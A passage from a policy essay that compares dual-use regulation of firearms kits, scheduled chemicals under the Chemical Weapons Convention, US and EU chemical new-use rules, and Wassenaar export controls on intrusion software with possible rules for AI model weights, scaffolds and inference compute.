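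ATF's 2022 rule brought many of these products under the Gun Control Act. It relied on the Act's definition of a firearm as a weapon that will fire, "is designed to" fire or "may readily be converted" to do so. Manufacturers and home gunsmiths challenged the rule before it took effect, and the lower courts held that the Act could not cover a kit or an unfinished receiver, however close to completion.

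The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in March 2025. Writing for the majority, Gorsuch first considered whether a kit of parts called "Buy Build Shoot" was a "weapon". He noted that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one if its purpose is plain. For example, someone who has just bought an unassembled table at IKEA still says that he bought a table.

The standard for ready conversion came from the statute itself, which gives the starter gun, used to fire blanks at sporting events, as an example of a weapon it covers. Courts had found that a person without special knowledge could convert a starter gun to live fire in less than an hour. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit produced a working gun in 21 minutes. Gorsuch concluded that if the starter gun met the standard, the kit did too. He also held that "frame or receiver"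 covers at least some unfinished frames and receivers, as ATF had maintained for decades.

Gorsuch thought the challengers' best argument was the one that had persuaded Scalia in 1992. Congress had mentioned combinations of parts in its definitions of silencers and destructive devices, but not in the definition at issue. ATF conceded that this definition did not cover triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines sold alone. Gorsuch agreed that the omission made the definition narrower, but not so narrow that it excluded every kit.

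Some kits may be so incomplete that nobody would call them weapons, but the Court did not decide where that limit lies. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole rather than its application to a particular product, so the Court needed only to find that some kits qualified as weapons.

Thomas objected that Congress had dropped "any part or parts" in 1968 and attached the words "readily be converted" to weapons, not to frames and receivers. He also warned that if an unfinished receiver is a receiver, the government might someday call the receiver of an ordinary AR-15 an unfinished machine gun receiver and make millions of owners criminals. The majority replied that the two statutes use different language, and noted the government's assurance that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machine gun receivers. Alito, in a separate dissent, questioned the standard the majority used to judge a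 challenge to an entire rule.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about sellers who could not tell whether the law covered their products. The government must prove that a person who violated the licensing, record-keeping or serial-number requirements knew the conduct was unlawful, but for background checks it generally needs to prove only that the seller knew the facts. Sotomayor thought the concern unfounded because manufacturers can send a product to ATF and ask how the agency classifies it.

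On August 17, 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule's provisions on kits and unfinished receivers were unconstitutionally vague and violated the right to bear arms, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The Supreme Court had decided only whether the statute allowed the rule. ATF had listed eight factors for judging whether someone can "readily" finish an item, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. O'Connor objected that the list was open-ended and gave no threshold for weighing the factors, which left "guesswork and intuition", according to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

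His order protects the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, but only for four of the company's products. It also leaves state laws in place (Schwaar, 2026, *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*).

### ATF's retreat in 2025 and 2026

By then ATF was reviewing its regulations under President Trump's executive order on gun rights. The review has had a different effect on each of the four answers to the problem of combined parts.

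ATF followed *Cargill* and removed bump stocks from its regulatory definitions of a machine gun on May 6, 2026. The Justice Department had already settled litigation in May 2025 over forced-reset triggers, which also speed up firing, after a Texas court relied on *Cargill* to hold that they were not machine guns. The statutory ban on parts that actually convert a weapon into a machine gun remains.

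The 2022 rule on kits and receivers was still under legal review in May 2026, according to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*. ATF had meanwhile proposed to weaken the rule's requirement that dealers keep sales records indefinitely. Under the proposal, described in *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, dealers could discard the records after 20 or 30 years. Serial numbers are less useful for tracing old guns if nobody has the matching records.

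ATF also proposed to rescind a 2023 rule on stabilizing braces, accessories that attach to the back of a pistol. According to a later ATF notice, the rule had classified most pistols with braces as short-barreled rifles, although the pistol itself was unchanged. Several courts blocked or overturned it. Without the rule, the statutory definition still depends on whether a weapon was designed and intended to be fired from the shoulder, so ATF would have to examine the individual gun.

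The registration requirement for short-barreled rifles has largely collapsed. Congress had cut the $200 tax on these rifles to zero but kept it for machine guns and destructive devices. The National Firearms Act rests on Congress's power to tax, so Judge James Hendrix ruled on August 5, 2026, that the registration requirement had no constitutional basis without a tax, as the gun-rights lawyer Halbrook (2026) explained in *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*. CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Trump ordered the Justice Department not to appeal.

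The ruling bound only the parties, but on October 9 the department stopped enforcing registration for these rifles and for silencers, except for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*, Associated Press). Background checks and machine gun registration continue. The weapon at issue in *Thompson/Center* is therefore much less regulated than it was, though the Court's reasoning about kits still stands.

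ATF has proposed easing import restrictions on some gun parts. The Congressional Research Service's *ATF's Proposed Rules for Firearms Imports* explains that ATF calls a frame, receiver or barrel "dual-use" if it suits both sporting and non-sporting guns. ATF had restricted what importers could build with such parts. Under the proposed test, according to *ATF Moves to Ease Import Restrictions on Dual-Use Frames, Receivers, and Barrels*, a part would need only one possible sporting configuration to be imported. Once it is in the country, its owner could use it in other guns if the assembly complies with the remaining federal laws.

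### Weights as the receiver, scaffolds as the other parts

Model weights resemble a receiver in that every AI system needs a model, and the weights are the easiest part to identify. But a receiver rule covers a part found in every gun, whatever the gun can do, as a way to check who is buying. This differs from the training compute thresholds that legislators have favored, which are meant to single out dangerous models. The closest AI equivalent to a receiver rule would be a duty to record and check transfers of weights. Regulators could enforce this duty without estimating what a scaffold might add to a model's capabilities, but legislators would still have to exempt the many small models that nobody worries about.

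Rules on conversion parts transfer less well to AI. An ordinary scaffold is not "solely and exclusively" for hacking, because programmers use the same software to fix bugs. Even a scaffold built to break into networks has lawful buyers, because companies hire security testers to attack their own systems. For the same reason, Souter's test would exempt almost every combination of model and scaffold. But a rule on any combination from which someone could assemble a hacking agent would cover ordinary programmers with a capable model and a command line.

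*Cargill* shows the risk of basing a legal definition on mechanism. A scaffold, like a bump stock, leaves the underlying mechanism unchanged. If a statute defined a dangerous model by its training compute, or by what it does in one response, a court could reasonably conclude that adding a scaffold made no legal difference. A definition based on results avoids this problem, but it has to specify the test conditions.

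The "readily converted" test is the firearms rule closest to what a legislator worried about scaffolds would need. Whether someone can turn a model into a capable agent also depends on time, expertise, equipment and expense, and the expense can be small. Unlike a gun kit, however, a model can become easier to convert after its release, as other people publish better scaffolds. Cheap manufacturing took decades to undermine the receiver rule, while scaffolds can improve within months. A model that is not readily converted when its developer releases it might therefore be readily converted a year later.

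The dispute over ATF's eight factors also suggests that a test should be more precise when the duty it triggers is more severe. A vague test may be tolerable if it only requires a developer to notify a regulator or run more evaluations, especially if the developer can ask for a ruling in advance. If a mistake could send someone to prison, courts are likely to want a more precise test. But sellers can design products to fall just short of a precise threshold. Before 2022, companies openly marketed "80 percent" receivers, named for how much of the work they had done before the law applied.

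The comparison between firearms and AI models is weakest on copying, because model weights can be copied at almost no cost and deleting one copy has no effect on the rest. A serial number identifies a single gun, and seizing that gun leaves one fewer in circulation. Digital files for 3D-printed guns are a closer parallel to weights. AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a challenge to a New Jersey law restricting the distribution of these files. Such a law targets sharing instead of trying to track each copy.

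Models that run on their developer's servers are easier to control than guns in one respect. A gun dealer checks a buyer once and then hands over the weapon, but a developer that keeps the weights can check customers repeatedly and cut off anyone who misuses the model, even if the customer supplied the scaffold.

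## Chemicals: scheduled substances, banned purposes and new uses

A gun law can attach its duties to the receiver because every gun has one, but chemicals have no equivalent part. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies have also used to kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty in force since 1997, bans holding toxic chemicals for the wrong purposes and lists the substances that governments most need to watch. Commercial chemicals law in the United States and the European Union can also regulate a substance one use at a time.

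### The purpose test

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on the chemicals' toxicity.

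Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Because of the second condition, a government cannot justify having a chemical just by stating a peaceful purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks might be able to justify a few grams of nerve agent, but hardly several tonnes.

The ban has no minimum quantity, which has caused trouble in the criminal laws that member states must pass to carry out the treaty. Prosecutors in the United States used the American statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on a door handle and a mailbox to hurt her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault, although three justices thought its words plainly did.

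Storing the parts of a chemical weapon separately does not avoid the ban. Article II covers them "together or separately", and OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical and its delivery system each count as a chemical weapon even if neither would work alone. In the *Thompson/Center* case, the gun company won because its kit had an obvious lawful use, but under the convention the holder must actually intend a lawful use and keep an amount that fits it.

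The treaty is narrower on hardware than on chemicals, covering only munitions and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical weapons. That wording is close to the American definition of machine gun conversion parts. An ordinary gas cylinder does not obviously qualify, though the gas inside may. The OPCW's examples of chemical weapons are somewhat broader and include civilian items that someone intends to use for a chemical attack.

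### Schedules, thresholds and mixtures

Inspectors cannot tell from a purpose test which of the world's chemical plants to visit, so the convention has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals that governments must report and OPCW may check. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the consolidated treaty text, states that these schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted chemical can still count as one.

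The schedules group chemicals by their danger and commercial value. Schedule 1 includes sarin, mustard gas and ricin. *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority (NACWC), reproduces the criteria for this schedule, which include past use as a weapon and a structure close to that of a chemical already listed in it. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that companies do not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which have been used as weapons but which industry may produce in bulk.

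For Schedules 2 and 3, and for some unlisted chemicals, the duties begin at a set quantity per plant site per year.

| Category | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
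| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 amounts cover producing, processing and consuming a chemical, while the others cover only production. A site has to declare Schedule 2 chemicals at one-tenth of the amount that permits an inspection, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). The OPCW therefore knows about many sites well before they handle enough to be inspected.

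Schedule 1 chemicals have much tighter limits. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare that production. Before one country sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must give the OPCW 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. Member states later relaxed the notice period for saxitoxin, a natural toxin, because medical and diagnostic work needs tiny amounts of it. Shipments of up to 5 milligrams for that work now require notice only by the time of transfer.

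The convention also requires governments to give notice of changes. They must tell the OPCW 180 days before a new Schedule 1 facility begins work. For Schedules 2 and 3, they report the coming year's plans in advance and must declare any additional activity at least five days before it starts. The UK government acknowledges in its guidance that companies may find such forecasts extremely difficult, which is why the treaty allows these extra declarations.

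Many commercial products contain diluted scheduled chemicals. The treaty generally exempts weak mixtures, unless the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight together pose a risk. That standard resembles the "readily converted" test for unfinished guns, but the member states set numerical limits for it. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) exempt mixtures in which a Schedule 2 precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical makes up 30% or less.

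Agreement on the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 took another nine years. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009) exempt mixtures that contain 1% or less from declaration. They also exempt mixtures of up to 10% if the annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold. If that threshold is 1 tonne, a plant that handles 15 tonnes of a 5% mixture in a year need not declare its 750 kilograms of the chemical, but a plant that handles 25 tonnes must declare its 1.25 tonnes. National governments then had to adopt the rule, and OPCW was still tracking their progress in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

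### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not in any schedule, and because it is not an organic chemical, the convention's residual categories do not cover its production either. If the convention had banned only listed substances, an army could have argued that the ban did not cover chlorine attacks.

OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian government helicopter dropped two cylinders on residential buildings in Douma on April 7, 2018, during an offensive to retake the city. One cylinder rapidly released chlorine inside a building and killed 43 people whom investigators identified. OPCW (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016, which injured 35 named people. In an earlier investigation, OPCW (2022) established that the weapon used there was an industrial chlorine cylinder. Euronews (2023) reported that Syria's government denied using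 chemical weapons.

Chlorine's lawful uses were no defense under the purpose test, because cylinders dropped from helicopters were not being used to disinfect water. But the test was useful only after the attacks. A full cylinder in a military depot looks much like one at a waterworks, and OPCW would not have learned where the chlorine was from any routine declaration. In March 2026, OPCW added a note to its Kafr Zeita report clarifying that industrial gas cylinders are intended for multiple uses.

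Assigning responsibility then took years. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, Russian vetoes in the United Nations Security Council ended a joint inquiry in late 2017. OPCW members voted in June 2018 to create another team, which began work a year later. For Douma, the team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, but Syria refused it access to the sites. Its report came almost five years after the attack, and the Kafr Zeita report took more than nine years. Syria first cooperated with the team after President Bashar al-Assad fled the country in December 2024.

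The team decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack, but it is not a court and leaves punishment to others. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements and draws lessons for AI.

### Novichok agents

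In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after exposure to the agent. Britain held the Russian state responsible, but Russia denied responsibility.

The agent was not in Schedule 1 at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon under Article II, since murder is not a permitted purpose. Because the agent was unlisted, a country that kept a small stock and described the work as defensive research did not have to count it toward the 1-tonne limit or follow the other Schedule 1 rules. An inspector who learned of the stock would have had to argue about the country's intentions.

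Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1, and Russia made separate proposals. The member states approved changes on November 27, 2019, and these took effect on June 7, 2020, about 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's consolidated treaty text shows no earlier change to the schedules since the convention entered into force.

OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains what the listing changed in practice. From June 7, governments had to notify OPCW of any transfer of the new chemicals between countries. If an undeclared facility was already working with them and planned to continue in 2021, its government had until October 2 to declare it, and inspectors would visit as soon as possible afterward. Anyone planning a new facility had to give 180 days' notice. Facilities that OPCW already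 knew about could keep working while their governments updated the paperwork.

Once a chemical is listed, a government that hides a facility or transfer involving it has broken a reporting rule, whatever it meant to do with the chemical. Inspectors can prove the violation with a sample of the chemical and evidence that the required form is missing. They can also act before anyone is hurt, which would be very hard if the rules only banned certain purposes. Listing also gives companies and customs officers specific chemicals to look for. By the end of 2023, governments had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*.

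The schedules have only 47 numbered entries but cover many more chemicals, because some entries describe a whole family by its structure, with named exceptions where needed. A manufacturer cannot avoid such an entry by changing one detail of a molecule if the result still fits the description. However, the original families did not include the Salisbury agent, so this method reduces the need to foresee new weapons but does not remove it.

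### Objections to the treaty's design

The obvious criticism of the schedules is that they are updated too slowly. They went unchanged for more than two decades, until an attack in the British city of Salisbury prompted a revision. Defenders can reply that a slow list does less harm when the convention also bans chemicals by purpose, since the agent used in Salisbury was illegal as a weapon even before it was listed. That reply doesn't apply to inspections, which depend on the lists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes limits on AI training and cites the convention as a model, accepts that any fixed compute threshold would soon go out of date. It suggests that experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it when new models reach the same test scores with less computing.

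Critics also object that intent is hard to prove. The "types and quantities" condition partly answers this, since an inspector can measure a stock without knowing what its owner intends. Before an attack, though, intent is still hard to prove for common chemicals, because a large stock of chlorine is consistent with several peaceful purposes. The Syrian cases suggest that after an attack, the harder task is often identifying the attacker. The purpose of a cylinder was clear once it had landed on a building, but investigators spent years establishing who had dropped it.

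A third weakness is that the system relies heavily on inspections, but the treaty limits their number and gives plants time to prepare. Schedule 2 sites receive at least 48 hours' notice, and Schedule 3 sites at least 120 hours. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, the yearly limit on inspections in a country is three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive no more than eight. Any member can also request a challenge inspection elsewhere, with as little as 12 hours' notice of the location, but inspectors still need the country to let them in.

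UK government guidance (2016) gives routine inspections the more modest aims of checking declarations, building confidence and deterring violations. A comparison with biological weapons suggests that even limited inspections are worth having. According to a US government analysis, the Biological Weapons Convention also bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no formal inspection system, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program under it until defectors exposed the work. They conclude that verification is essential. The comparison is imperfect because Syria violated the chemical treaty despite its inspections, but it does show how little a purpose test can achieve without verification.

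### Notice of a new use in American law

The convention treats most peaceful uses alike. A commercial regulator often needs finer distinctions, because a solvent that is safe in a sealed factory may be dangerous in a household spray. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designate uses of a chemical as "significant new uses". Anyone who wants to manufacture or process the chemical for such a use must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand.

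Section 5 of the Act tells EPA to consider all relevant factors before it designates a use, including four in particular:

- the projected volume of manufacturing and processing;
- how far the use changes the type or form of people's or the environment's exposure;
- how far it increases the size and duration of that exposure;
- how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical.

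Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the company cannot begin the new use until EPA has reviewed the risk and made a decision, even if the 90 days have passed. EPA may allow the use, restrict it or prohibit it.

EPA's 2019 rule on asbestos shows why requiring notice can matter even for a substance long known to be dangerous. EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. Manufacturers gave up many of the products anyway, but no law stopped them from starting again. The 2019 rule designated these abandoned uses as significant new uses, including roofing felt, vinyl floor tiles and adhesives. A company that wanted to sell asbestos floor tiles again would first have to notify EPA and wait for its decision.

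Opponents wanted a complete ban and feared that the rule offered companies a route to approval. EPA replied that without it, companies could have resumed these uses without telling anyone. Both points are fair. A notice rule gives a regulator time to act, but the regulator may still allow the use. Such a rule also covers only new uses, so EPA needed a separate one, adopted in 2024, to ban continuing uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

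That limitation gives companies a reason to start a use before a rule can take effect, so EPA sets the cutoff at or near the date it proposes the rule. A company that begins the use after that date must stop when the final rule takes effect and then give notice like any other company.

EPA also uses these rules to extend conditions from one company to a whole industry. A company that invents a chemical must notify EPA before manufacturing it, and EPA may respond with an order that, for example, requires protective equipment or limits production. The order binds only that company, but a significant new use rule can then require any other company to notify EPA before departing from the same conditions. Some rules treat production above a set volume as a new use. Others cover any use that the inventor did not describe in the original notice, so EPA does not have to predict every dangerous application.

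EPA's general regulations also place duties on suppliers. A manufacturer that sells a covered chemical can usually avoid filing a notice itself if it tells its customers about the restrictions. If it learns that a customer has begun a significant new use without notice, it generally has to either stop supplying that customer or alert EPA and obtain assurances that the customer will comply.

### Permission for each use in the European Union

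The European Union's main chemicals law, the REACH regulation of 2006, requires more than notice for the most hazardous substances, including those that cause cancer and those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Regulators first place such a substance on a candidate list. The European Commission may then add it to Annex XIV, the authorisation list, and set a "sunset date". After that date, no company may use the substance, or sell it for a use, without an authorisation covering that use, unless an exemption applies.

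An applicant can obtain an authorisation in two ways. It can show that it adequately controls the risk, although this option is not available for some substances, including those for which nobody can establish a safe level. Otherwise it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions, and the Commission decides. Each authorisation has a review date, so a company may lose its permission once a safer substitute becomes available.

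REACH therefore reverses the American arrangement. EPA must designate a use before anyone has to give notice of it, whereas under REACH nobody may use a substance listed in Annex XIV after its sunset date without an authorisation or an exemption. Customers can rely on a supplier's authorisation if they keep to its conditions, but they must notify the European Chemicals Agency. This spares thousands of small companies from applying separately. It also gives suppliers a reason to describe a use so broadly that it covers all their customers.

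Chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing chemical that companies use to plate metal, shows what can go wrong. In 2020 the Commission authorised several broad uses for a group of suppliers. The European Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of the decision because the Commission had not properly established the risks to workers or the lack of alternatives across such varied uses. Many companies then had to seek permission for their own plants. Faced with many applications, the Commission asked the agency that year to prepare a general restriction on chromium compounds of this kind to replace individual authorisations.

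Individual permission works best when a substance has few uses and regulators can learn about each one. When there are many uses, regulators must either grant broad permissions they cannot properly assess or take on more applications than they can handle. A general rule with exposure limits may be less precise, but regulators can enforce it.

### Quantities and new uses in AI

The nearest AI counterpart to the convention's quantity limits would be a limit on inference compute. Users consume compute as they do a chemical, and suppliers can measure it. The number of copies of a model is a poorer match, because each copy of the weights is as capable as the original, whereas a tonne of a chemical does less harm once it is divided among a hundred guarded laboratories.

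Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection would be useful for AI as well. AISI found that success at hacking tasks rises steadily with the token budget, so no single number separates safe use from dangerous use. A regulator could require a report at one level of computing and reserve inspections for ten times that level, as the convention does for Schedule 2 chemicals. It would also have to prevent users from splitting their work to stay under the thresholds. The convention counts chemicals by plant site, and a similar AI rule that counted tokens by account would miss someone who used twenty accounts.

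Quantities could also help to show intent. If a customer claims to be studying for an exam but runs attack software against a thousand companies, the kind and amount of computing don't fit the stated purpose. They would fit for a security firm that runs the same software at length against one client's network, with the client's permission. This is easier to check when the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps records. An open-weight model that people run at home is in much the same position as chlorine, since the law can punish an attack but doesn't require routine declarations that could warn of one.

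The convention's rule for mixtures depends on how easily someone could recover the chemical. A safeguard may keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks, just as dilution makes a chemical less useful for weapons. Model developers already have to consider how easily someone could remove the safeguard, and a regulator could do the same. For open-weight models, the regulator should take into account that users can retrain them. An exemption based only on how the model behaves at release would be too generous.

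Requiring notice of a new use may be the most practical of these ideas for scaffolds. Whoever plans the change, often someone other than the model's developer, must give notice before making it. The number of people who use a system, the tools it controls and how long it runs without supervision are rough equivalents of a chemical's volume and exposure. A legislator could designate unsupervised access to a command line as a significant new use of a model that its developer had tested only as a chatbot.

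But programmers give models new tools every day, and a 90-day wait for each one would stop much harmless work. Europe's experience with chromium suggests that a regulator could not judge each new tool individually. A notice rule for AI would have to apply only to the most capable models, and only to a few large changes, such as a new class of tools or a much bigger inference budget. It could also follow EPA in covering any use outside those the developer originally described, as long as the descriptions were not so broad that they covered everything or so narrow that every customer had to file a notice.

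The duties on chemical suppliers would be easy to apply to companies that provide models over the internet. Such a company could tell customers which uses require notice and cut off those who fail to give it.

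## Export controls on hacking tools, 2013 to 2022

Export controls also make suppliers check who their customers are and what they plan to do. In 2013 a group of governments extended these controls to tools for breaking into computers. They listed the equipment and software that create, deliver and direct hacking programs, but not the programs themselves. A law on scaffolds would raise the same drafting problem, since it too would regulate the apparatus around a digital object. The United States took more than eight years to bring a rule implementing the 2013 agreement into force.

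### Lists, licenses and exceptions

An export control requires a company to get a government license before it sends certain items abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls most dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its control list describes each item in technical terms and gives the reasons for controlling it. A chart then shows which destinations require a license for each reason. Emailing software or technical know-how abroad counts as exporting it. The same system covers advanced AI chips.

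Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, a license exception lets exporters ship a listed item without a license on stated conditions. An end-use control requires a license for an item that would otherwise need none, because of its known purpose or recipient. The European Union adopted one for cyber-surveillance items in 2021. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, exporters must seek approval once they learn that a customer is likely to use such an item in connection with human rights violations, even if the item is not listed.

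Governments coordinate their export control lists so that exporters in one country don't lose business to less regulated rivals in another. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 member countries in 2015, revises its lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus each December. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, notes that the arrangement cannot bind its members, so each government has to put the changes into its own law. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that South Africa's law referred to the 2010 lists, so later additions had no effect there until the law was amended. Israel, which is not a member, adopted every update automatically.

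### The 2013 entries

The Arab Spring uprisings revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software sold by Western companies. In response, Britain and France negotiated export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement on "intrusion software" and on systems that monitor internet traffic.

To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program followed instructions from outside. A note excluded debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices.

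Exporters did not need a license for intrusion software as such. The new entries covered:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- technology, including technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

Hinck gives RCS, a surveillance toolkit that police and intelligence agencies could buy from the Italian company Hacking Team, as an example of the intended target. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, suggest that the drafters chose this indirect approach because researchers study hacking programs by sending one another samples, and a control on the programs themselves would have interfered with that. But the entry on technology partly defeated this purpose, because a researcher could send a hacking program to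 a colleague abroad without a license but might need a license to explain how to write it.

### The American proposal and its critics

In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed to require a license to export these items to any country except Canada. The entries would include products that test networks for weaknesses and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" (Federal Register, 2015). Almost no license exceptions would apply. Applicants would have to describe what their product did, including any functions supplied by other companies' components, and hand over parts of the source code on request. The department planned to favor applications for exports to certain recipients, such as the British and Australian governments, and generally to refuse licenses for items that supported attacks on previously unknown flaws.

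Security companies have to study attacks to defend against them, so they write and share much of the same software as attackers. The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments on its proposal. Many commenters objected that the entries were too broad, that lawful business would need too many licenses, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Officials published answers to 32 common questions, but these drew more complaints, according to Learn Export Compliance. A lawyer for an industry coalition told SC Media that a list of items was the wrong way to keep such software from particular governments. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls.

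Bratus and colleagues had predicted much of this in October 2014. They argued that the definition mistook a technique for one of its uses. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that changes how other programs run, which companies use to patch, monitor and debug software. The tools for building and automating such software would then need licenses too, although programmers make most software safer through automation. Detours appears to meet only half of the definition, which also requires a design that evades monitoring or defeats protections. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, replied that this condition excludes little of practical value. Criminals also protect their malware, so defenders routinely have to defeat those protections.

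Bratus's deeper objection was to the phrase "standard execution path". The drafters wanted a technical description that did not depend on anyone's intentions. But a program's only standard behavior is what its programmers meant it to do, and nobody can reliably work that out from the code. Programmers themselves argue over whether an odd behavior is a flaw or a feature. The definition therefore depended on the intent of the people who wrote the program under attack, which the exporter of a hacking tool may have no way of knowing.

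Bratus and colleagues proposed defining "exfiltration software" instead, as software designed to send out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition would have covered spyware and spared most defensive tools. It would have missed software that destroys data without sending it anywhere, but their aim was to limit surveillance, not sabotage.

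### From the tool to its use

In 2016, American negotiators failed to persuade the other Wassenaar members to narrow the controls, but they succeeded in December 2017. The old text covered the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it, which the new text replaced with the narrower phrase "command and control". The new text also exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, as well as software limited to basic updates that the system's owner or administrator has authorized. The definition of intrusion software did not change. Hinck doubted that the exemptions would help legitimate tools with other purposes.

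The Commerce Department adopted the revised text in October 2021, and its rule took effect on March 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) kept the tools on the control list but added a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, for most destinations. Whether a seller can use it depends on the country, the buyer and the purpose. Exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries never qualify. Sales to government bodies in many more countries generally need a license. So do sales to private buyers in some countries, unless the buyer is a bank, an insurer, a hospital or a subsidiary of an American company.

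For a network-testing tool covered by the new entries, the country groups given in the 2021 rule produce these results:

| Buyer | Can the seller use the exception? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Israel | Yes |
| Government ministry in Israel | No |
| Private security firm in Cyprus | No |
| Private bank in Cyprus | Yes |

In every case, the seller loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". Under this rule, even a sale of spyware to a friendly country's police needs a license, because police do not ask a suspect's permission before searching a phone. A sale of the same software to a security firm that will test a client's network with the client's consent may not need one.

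The American rule thus made the owner's permission a condition of the exception, whereas Bratus and colleagues had wanted it in the definition. A definition based on permission would have removed many defensive tools from the list, but under the American rule sellers still have to classify their products and check their customers. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) criticized the exception for depending so much on the facts of each sale that it would be useful for only a narrow subset of exports.

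The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries could use the exception and only 50 would need a license. The estimate is rough because the bureau had no data on the new categories and worked from total exports of telecommunications and computer services. The bureau also estimated that the paperwork would cost all companies together $2,520 a year, which covers license applications but not the work of deciding whether a license is needed. One commenter called that figure a gross underestimate.

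Twelve people or organizations commented on the 2021 rule, far fewer than in 2015. One company warned that its staff would have to check whether outside researchers worked for a government before discussing flaws with them. The department agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement, according to the Federal Register (2022).

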